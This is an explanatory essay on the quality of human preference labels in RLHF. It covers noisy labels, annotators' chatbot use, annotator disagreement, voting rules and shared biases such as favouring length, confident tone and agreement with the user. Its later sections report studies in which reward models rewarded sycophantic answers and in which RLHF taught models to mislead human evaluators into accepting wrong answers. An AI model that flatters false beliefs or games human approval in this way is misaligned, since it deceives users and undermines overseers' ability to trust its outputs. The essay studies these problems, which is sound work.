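Public datasets seem to vary widely in how noisy their labels are. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a standard program for finding suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public comparisons and 48% in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit replies, but only 3.6% in NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset.

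A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on all of Anthropic's labels disagreed with 25% of them. Applying the formula for independent mistakes to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and its researchers gives a similar error rate. An error rate of about a quarter therefore seems more plausible than 39%, though all three figures rest on strong assumptions.

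Unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement. In most of the conflicts over model answers and research ideas, one annotator marked a tie and another picked a winner. Annotators can't apply the same threshold for a tie unless the instructions define it.

Annotators may also work too fast. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the earlier conversation and the two answers together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take around four minutes to read without any fact-checking. An annotator who finishes in one minute has skipped most of the text. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

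Others work for too long. One worker in the article that 科技迷M carried had just lost a project without warning when Mercor offered her another, rating chatbot conversations. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. There is no measure of how good her late ratings were, but because projects can end suddenly, workers have a strong reason to keep working when they are tired.

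Lack of expertise is harder to detect from agreement, because two annotators who don't know that honey is dangerous for babies can agree on the wrong answer. Experts don't always agree. Those who compared research reports agreed slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors did on more general material. The experts agreed most on law and science, where a reader can check many of the claims.

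### Annotators who use chatbots

Some annotators have a chatbot do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. The firings don't show how many people broke the rules or how much of their work reached a model.

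*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared Prolific and Mechanical Turk by running the same five-minute survey with about 50 people on each platform. All were in the United States and had approval ratings above 98%. Software flagged 8% of the Prolific participants as using language models, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that one person or group answered many times.

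*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a higher figure from 2025, when 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. That figure is self-reported, while the 8% comes from looking for signs of use in one short survey, so they aren't directly comparable.

None of these surveys measured preference work, and a managed vendor has more control over its annotators than a researcher who posts a survey. Still, the Mechanical Turk result should worry anyone who wants to copy Anthropic's 2022 project, which got about 80% of its comparisons there. Selecting workers with high approval ratings would no longer be much of a safeguard.

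Chatbot use can also make the labels look more reliable than they are. If three annotators paste the same pair of responses into the same chatbot, they will probably report the same choice. Agreement rises, but the developer has paid three people for labels that all came from one model. Copied choices are also harder to detect than copied text, because a click has no phrasing to check.

Researchers can disable copying and pasting, show prompts as images or tell people not to use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* concludes that such measures can reduce AI use but do not eliminate it.

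### Answers with no preference behind them

Even an honest, careful annotator may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggests that they answered without having a settled opinion.

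The researchers divide annotators' answers into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, in which people scored models' replies on a scale up to 100. Each row shows one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

| Type | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
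| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a judgement about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

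To tell them apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency:

- **Time.** Does the annotator judge the same item the same way later?
- **Wording.** Does the judgement survive a rephrasing that keeps the meaning?
- **Order.** Does it depend on which item came first?
- **Related items.** Does the annotator take a similar position on other items about the same value?

An annotator can pass all four checks and still interpret the question differently from other annotators. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may be consistent while judging a different quality. To detect this, a developer has to compare groups of annotators statistically or ask annotators how they understood the question.

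The researchers then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and in 20% of these pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

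Of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, 44 involved an identical prompt and reply. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Since all 44 were inconsistent, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general. The classification also depends on someone deciding whether a reply gave people any reason to have a preference.

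For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The inconsistent annotators therefore made the combined labels more permissive, rather than just adding random noise around the same average.

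This doesn't show that the remaining labels were better. Someone who rated every prompt 100 would pass every consistency test, and ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Filtering for consistency may therefore partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, which limits how far the argument applies to ordinary comparisons. Both datasets contain ratings of single items, many on moral or political subjects, and choosing the clearer of two recipes is easier than rating one greeting out of 100. The three-day repeat test supports the concession, since strong preferences were more stable than slight ones.

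Anthropic and Meta both found that the answers in a pair became harder to tell apart as their models improved, so clear preferences make up less and less of the data. Even strong preferences stayed the same only 74% of the time in the repeat test, though this figure comes from just 46 comparisons.

An experiment in Wu's study seems to support the sceptics. Fifty people on Prolific chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

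The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices. Participants chose before the swap, with both answers in front of them, and some wrote reasons that still fitted their original choice. But the results suggest that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that an annotator compared the answers carefully. The same people agreed with Anthropic's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

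### Which remedies work?

One cheap check is to show annotators some of the same pairs again a few days later. It doesn't require an answer key, and Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeats would be worthwhile. The check works better for judging a whole project than one person, because an annotator who is 80% consistent could easily score from 65% to 95% on 20 repeated pairs.

If each annotator is right 84% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. The developer can get the same majority verdict by collecting two judgements and asking for a third only when they differ. At 73% agreement, this takes an average of 2.27 judgements per pair instead of 3. However, if the disagreements come from pairs where everyone is guessing, the majority verdict on those pairs is also a guess.

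Expert review can catch misread prompts and false claims. For *HelpSteer* (2023), at least two people at Scale AI reviewed each annotation, alongside automatic checks, and NVIDIA then did its own checks. This may be why Pan and colleagues' program found so few suspicious labels in the dataset. But according to Wang and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's harder chat questions. One trained on its successor, HelpSteer2, scored above 80%. Clean labels are therefore not enough if the dataset doesn't cover the distinctions a reward model needs to learn.

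Filtering produces the highest agreement figures, which need the most careful interpretation. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the weighted kappa of the raw judgements was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA kept only the three closest judgements and dropped disputed pairs, and to 0.878 with ties also excluded. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a similar rise for helpfulness ratings, from 0.465 to 0.706.

Some of this improvement is automatic. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between A and B. At least three must choose the same answer, so keeping the three closest judgements produces perfect agreement even though every choice was random. The 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* needs the same caution because NVIDIA calculated it after filtering. The figure from before filtering is a better measure of how reliably people judged, and the reward models' benchmark results are better evidence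 that the filtered data was useful.

A developer can also use a model to find bad labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested this by keeping only the pairs on which a model was confident. When errors were random, the share of wrong labels stayed the same however strict the filter was. When errors clustered on close pairs, as people's errors do, filtering helped even when it removed more than half of the data. But a very strict filter made results worse because it left too little data.

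Other researchers reverse suspicious labels instead of dropping them. *RLTHF* reversed the 25% of Anthropic's labels that conflicted with its reward model, and a model trained with DPO on the resulting labels improved more than one trained on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference harmed its reward model, and that reversing their labels helped. But the corrections come from a model trained on the same labels, so if most annotators favour confident-sounding answers, the model may reverse the labels of the minority who noticed that an answer was wrong.

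Training itself can also allow for errors. The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats every label as probably right instead of certainly right:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap)

The gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and ε is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. With ε at 0.1, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so one mistaken label can't push two scores apart without limit. But ε is the same for every pair, although people mislabel close pairs far more often than obvious ones.

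Newer methods try to estimate the risk that each example is mislabeled. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) adapts DPO to predict how likely each label is to be reversed, using features such as the answers' length. As the researchers reversed more labels, the adapted version's accuracy fell less than other methods' did. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM checks whether each score fits the model's predictions for similar texts and excludes a chosen share of the worst-fitting examples from training. It beat earlier methods on several benchmarks.

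Researchers usually test such methods by adding errors to existing data, because they then know which labels are wrong. Real errors may follow patterns that nobody thought to simulate. Ghafouri and colleagues also object that a single estimate of noise doesn't distinguish a random score for a greeting from a judgement that depends on how the question is worded. A developer might reasonably drop the greeting, but reword the question in the second case and ask it again.

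## When annotators disagree, whose judgement should count?

Annotators can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer expresses hope that the user's faith will bring them strength, and another is a reminder that healing takes time. Two annotators could read both carefully and still choose differently because their beliefs differ.

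Suppose six of ten annotators choose the secular answer and four choose the religious one. If the developer takes a majority vote, the training data records only a win for the secular answer, just as it would if all ten had agreed.

If the developer trains a reward model on all ten choices instead, the secular answer scores about 0.41 higher. The minority's choices narrow the gap, but ten people who all found the answers almost equally good could produce the same score difference. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates this difference. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the best model under the RLHF formula gives the secular answer about 58 times as often. A view held by 40% of the annotators would appear in fewer than 2% of the answers.

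### What are the annotators for?

Whether this matters depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension.** Annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. If the designers think an annotator got something wrong, they can simply overrule the judgement.
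- **Evidence.** Annotators know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence are being irrational.
- **Authority.** Annotators decide on behalf of the public, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Their judgements count because of who they are, so they have to be a random or representative group, and the developer has to accept their decisions even when it disagrees.

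Each role calls for a different way of collecting data.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to treat a 6–4 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As error, which the designers can correct |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually take the majority view |
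| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | Record the 60% and the 40% |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Use a rule that the losing side could accept as fair |

If annotators are standing in for the designers, a developer can compare their answers with the designers' own. High agreement between annotators is a good sign when they are judging a fact, but a representative sample of a divided community should disagree, and removing the dissenters makes the sample unrepresentative.

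Coyne argues that majority rule is a natural starting point for the authority role because people who vote on many questions usually win some of them. That argument is weaker for a group that loses every time.

Coyne recommends having people in different roles judge different qualities. Designers can settle the assistant's tone, since it is their product. Experts should judge medical facts, and a community should judge what offends it. The public should decide whether an assistant says who won a disputed election, because although the question has a factual answer, choosing whether to answer it is political. The grieving user doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the best answer depends on what that user believes, which none of the ten annotators knows.

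### Testing the idea on InstructGPT

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and their screening test favoured candidates who agreed with them. The screening and the shared chat room for hard cases make sense for that purpose. If the aim were to consult the public, the screening would defeat it by turning people away for having different views.

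Other parts of the project fit less well. The researchers asked candidates to name the cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech, which treats annotators as a source of knowledge that the researchers lacked. They also told annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to use. One annotator might guess at company policy while another gave a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like these may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

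OpenAI's data contained little information about minority views because, to save money, the company had only one annotator judge most comparisons. In each of those comparisons, a minority view was either the only one recorded or missing. The researchers recognised this problem and suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the judgements of annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

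Coyne warns most seriously about developers who present annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the results. The annotators then appear partly to blame for a harmful answer, even though the developer alone made the decision. OpenAI largely avoided this by stating whose preferences it had used.

### Do groups of people want different things?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Participants first described their backgrounds, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. Each then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived.

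Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers wanted participants' own opinions, so they gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

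The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were noisy. Participants' scores for near-identical items could also be inconsistent, as the later re-analysis of PRISM showed.

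A simulation using the US sample repeatedly drew 100 people, selected the model they rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everyone else. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the whole sample at least as well as a representative group's choice did, but it suited non-white participants less well. An average over the whole population can therefore hide a loss for a minority. No model pleased everyone, and even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four shown.

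PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in taste are mixed up with differences in what people asked. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by drawing all its prompts and answers from one fixed set about gender. Its 1,095 participants in the US and Germany each rated five answers. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale.

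People within each group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group the researchers trained models on. Knowing that an annotator is a woman or a conservative therefore helps fairly little in predicting how she will judge a particular answer. Differences would probably be smaller for ordinary requests, because the topic was likely to divide people and the answers came from a model without safety training.

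### Most disagreements are about style

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied more everyday requests in two datasets with several judgements per pair of answers. They set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators still preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, and on 24% in HelpSteer2 when the researchers restored the pairs that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement.

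The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
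| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A wrong method for a maths problem |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet |

The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the table suggests that most disagreements are about taste or interpretation, not politics or religion. Better prompts and clearer instructions could settle some of them. The 0% for refusals reflects which requests HelpSteer2 contains, so it doesn't mean people agree about safety.

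Ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the researchers trained them on every individual judgement. Training an assistant with such a model therefore doesn't reward it for treating a divisive question differently from an easy one.

### Annotators can only choose from what they see

Disagreement can't appear in the data if all the answers take the same side. For the study with the grieving user, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, they chose among four answers. The researchers had selected model-generated answers, some to reflect traditional or secular values and others to emphasise security or self-expression.

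The 21 models tested did not show the wide differences found among people in every country. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered the positions of only 41% of participants. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write four together and to make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. In a further test, GPT-4o chose the answers that best fitted a particular value, and the researchers fine-tuned models on those choices. Models trained on ordinary sets barely moved towards the value. With the varied sets, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals about 70–90% of the time. This shows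 that models can learn a value from the varied sets, but the test did not measure whether people would like the result.

The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how annotators' opinions differ on the same prompt.

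### When more than one answer is acceptable

Forcing annotators to choose one answer can also create a winner where they would have accepted several. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, including Sabah and Sarawak. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training on the more popular answer discards another valid one.

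Twenty Malaysian participants saw prompts based on local online discussions, with three answers to each. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, and could accept all of them or none. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more people.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have led about 80% of prompts to pass the same test. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, the winning answer gave practical advice, and the runner-up explained the tension between national identity and office habits. Two of the three participants accepted the runner-up, which a single-winner rule would have excluded.

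Annotators can accept two answers and still prefer one, and a user normally wants only one. For many prompts, training on the favourite loses little. It loses more when the discarded answer contains something the favourite lacks, such as the date 1963 for a reader in Sabah. In that case the best answer would probably give both dates.

### Choosing a rule on purpose

Developers who pool comparisons from different annotators are implicitly using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it is trained on unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

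This rule doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. In one example, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the money lose a great deal.

To see how the rules differ, suppose the ten annotators rate three answers to the grieving user out of 10. The third answer asks whether the user finds comfort in faith. Six annotators give the secular answer 8, the religious answer 2 and the third answer 6. The other four give the secular answer 2, the religious answer 9 and the third answer 6.

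| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Secular answer | Six people like it best |
| Borda count | Secular answer | It wins 60% of comparisons, against 50% for the question |
| Highest average rating | Question | It averages 6.0, against 5.6 for the secular answer |
| Best result for the least satisfied group | Question | Nobody rates it below 6 |

Averages also have a weakness, because one person's 8 may be another's 6. People can also manipulate these rules. If the four religious annotators pretend to like the question better than the religious answer, the question's Borda count rises to 70% and it wins, giving them their second choice instead of their last. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

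A developer might instead try to match the population by giving the secular answer 60% of the time and the religious one 40%. If users are divided like the annotators, 48% of them would get the answer they like less, compared with 40% if everyone got the secular answer. Varying the answers doesn't help much unless users tend to get the one they prefer.

Coyne describes two methods that make explicit whose judgement counts. "Jury learning", from 2022, predicts how each annotator would judge an item and lets the developer decide which people count and in what proportions. A 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues gives priority in training to the groups for which the model performs worst.

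Other methods predict how much people will disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer an average score and an estimate of how much people's scores would vary. On MultiPref, their model predicted people's choices as accurately as an ordinary one. When given one pair of answers that annotators disagreed about and one that they agreed about, it identified the disputed pair 62% of the time, while an ordinary model did slightly worse than chance. Their model is too unreliable to settle individual cases, but it could help a developer find prompts that need more annotators.

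The developer can then penalise answers that divide people, which are those with a wide spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, where the hidden disagreement was between comparisons made for helpfulness and those made for harmlessness. The penalty made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

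A developer can also train a separate model for each group of annotators. Ali and colleagues did so with ratings from men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and white participants. The models differed by only 3 to 5 percentage points in toxicity or emotional awareness, so separate models may not be worth the effort for such broad groups.

### Objections and replies

Collecting many judgements of each prompt is expensive. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, and ten judgements of a prompt cost about ten times as much as one. Collecting data separately for each quality would cost more still. But not every prompt needs ten judges, and a developer who already has several ratings can make some improvements without paying for more. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's. Averaging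 the ratings did nearly as well, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more training examples. But the study used GPT-4o-mini to measure toxicity, and it didn't test whether minorities preferred the resulting models.

**Each annotator provides too little data.** The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Even if all 67 comparisons were between a short answer and a long one, an estimate of how often the person prefers short answers could be off by 12 percentage points either way. With 19 comparisons, it could be off by 22.

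Surveys offer a way around this for countries, though not for individuals. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used a long-running survey of values, taking the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned these answers into about 500,000 invented prompts, each with one response the person would probably like and one they would probably dislike. *PLURAL* then trained separate models for five of the countries. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged the responses of their country's model more typical of national values than those of the comparison models. But a response can be typical of India without suiting a particular Indian user, and the YouGov survey found wide differences within every country.

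**It leads to pandering.** Kirk and colleagues point out that what people prefer may be bad for them. Some participants wanted models that seemed more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. A model fitted to one person's taste could also learn to confirm their mistakes. Coyne's distinction partly answers this objection, since an assistant can adapt its tone to the user but rely on experts for the dose of a medicine. This distinction is harder to apply when people disagree about whether a question is factual.

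Safety needs one standard for all users, because a harmful answer can hurt people other than the user who wanted it. If an assistant were more permissive with some groups, anyone could also claim to belong to one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever any annotator thinks an answer is unsafe. This protects minorities who notice a danger that others miss, but the policy gets stricter as the panel grows. If each annotator wrongly objects to 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, a panel of ten would block about 40% of them.

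Ali and colleagues reply that there is no neutral standard, because people from different groups see different harms. Their results support consulting many groups, but don't show that each group needs its own safety rules. The model that reduced toxicity most was trained on everyone's ratings and would treat every user the same way.

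## Which faults do annotators share, and what do they do to the model?

When most annotators make the same mistake, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident, their labels look consistent, so the mistake is harder to spot in the data than a disagreement. The reward model then learns the mistake too.

### Why a shared bias is worse than random error

Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores, and a developer can partly make up for them with more data, but more data doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, the recorded share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. In 10,000, it will usually be between 54% and 56%, so the reward model learns more reliably to score longer answers higher.

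Asking more people about each pair can make the labels less accurate. If each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing a persuasive but false answer, a majority of five will choose it 32% of the time. But if the chance is 60%, the majority will choose it 68% of the time.

Training then enlarges the bias. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. Suppose a reward model scores long answers 0.2 points higher than equally good short ones, and good answers 1 point higher than mediocre ones. Suppose also that half of the assistant's answers are long, and a quarter of each length are good. The developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

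| Answers sampled | Chance that the kept answer is good | Chance that it is long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 66% |
| 4 | 68% | 71% |
| 16 | 99% | 89% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 16 samples, there is usually at least one good long answer, and it scores 0.2 points higher than every good short one. Real answers rarely tie on quality, so the effect would normally grow more slowly. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 7.4, which raises the share of long answers from 50% to 88%.

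### Length, lists and jargon

A longer answer is often better because it has room for more information. To separate features like length from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to give one version more of it. For example, one answer said that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vaguer version said that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons.

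The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer higher in 60.1%. People mostly preferred the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time.

Part of the bias was already in the training data, which the paper treats as human preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. But the reward models were more biased. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. One likely reason is that jargon often comes with expertise. If annotators choose expert answers, a reward model can't easily separate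 the expertise from the jargon, and may then reward jargon that adds nothing.

Not everyone prefers longer answers, as the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* showed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that longer answers got higher ratings only up to the point where they became repetitive.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they added hidden instructions to write with authority or to sound unsure. One group of annotators rated the answers' overall quality, and another marked specific errors. The researchers then checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

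| Style of answer | Annotators found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise in the error rate they found, from 20.3% to 24.6%, amounts to two or three answers and could be chance. But the annotators clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

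Annotators were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have done this thoroughly, because the pay rates imply that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Overall ratings didn't make up for the missed errors. In another experiment in the same paper, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF makes a model sound surer than it should.

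### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out what the company's annotators had rewarded. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from those features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

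No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though truthfulness also helped. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, slightly more than the length bonus in the worked example. The crowdworkers had also written the prompts, so some may have been favoring answers that agreed with them.

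In a separate experiment, other people judged answers to users who held a misconception. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred these answers to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

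Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because they had no internet access and the sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive. It still shows that people can reward agreement with a false belief because the argument for it convinces them, even without flattery.

### Opening words

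Lambert lists another common fault, prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on whether it wins. The study cited for this, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), tests something narrower. The researchers trained a reward model on Reddit users' votes for legal advice, then had it compare two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman." and the other "I am a man."

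An unbiased reward model would choose each copy half the time. This one chose the woman's copy about 90% of the time, and chose it over a copy with no introduction almost 99% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman." to only the worse of two different answers, the reward model's accuracy fell 18 percentage points from about 79%.

Kumar and colleagues found biases of this kind with all seven language models they tried, and concluded that the reward models learned them from the data. But no annotator judged the added sentences, so the study doesn't show that people give too much weight to opening words. The reward models may instead have given odd scores because the added text was unlike anything in their training data. A better test would swap the first sentences of two answers and check whether annotators change their preference.

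### When wrong answers become more convincing

If people approve wrong answers that look right, training a model on their approval could produce more such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could read the passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

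For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had made in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
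|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

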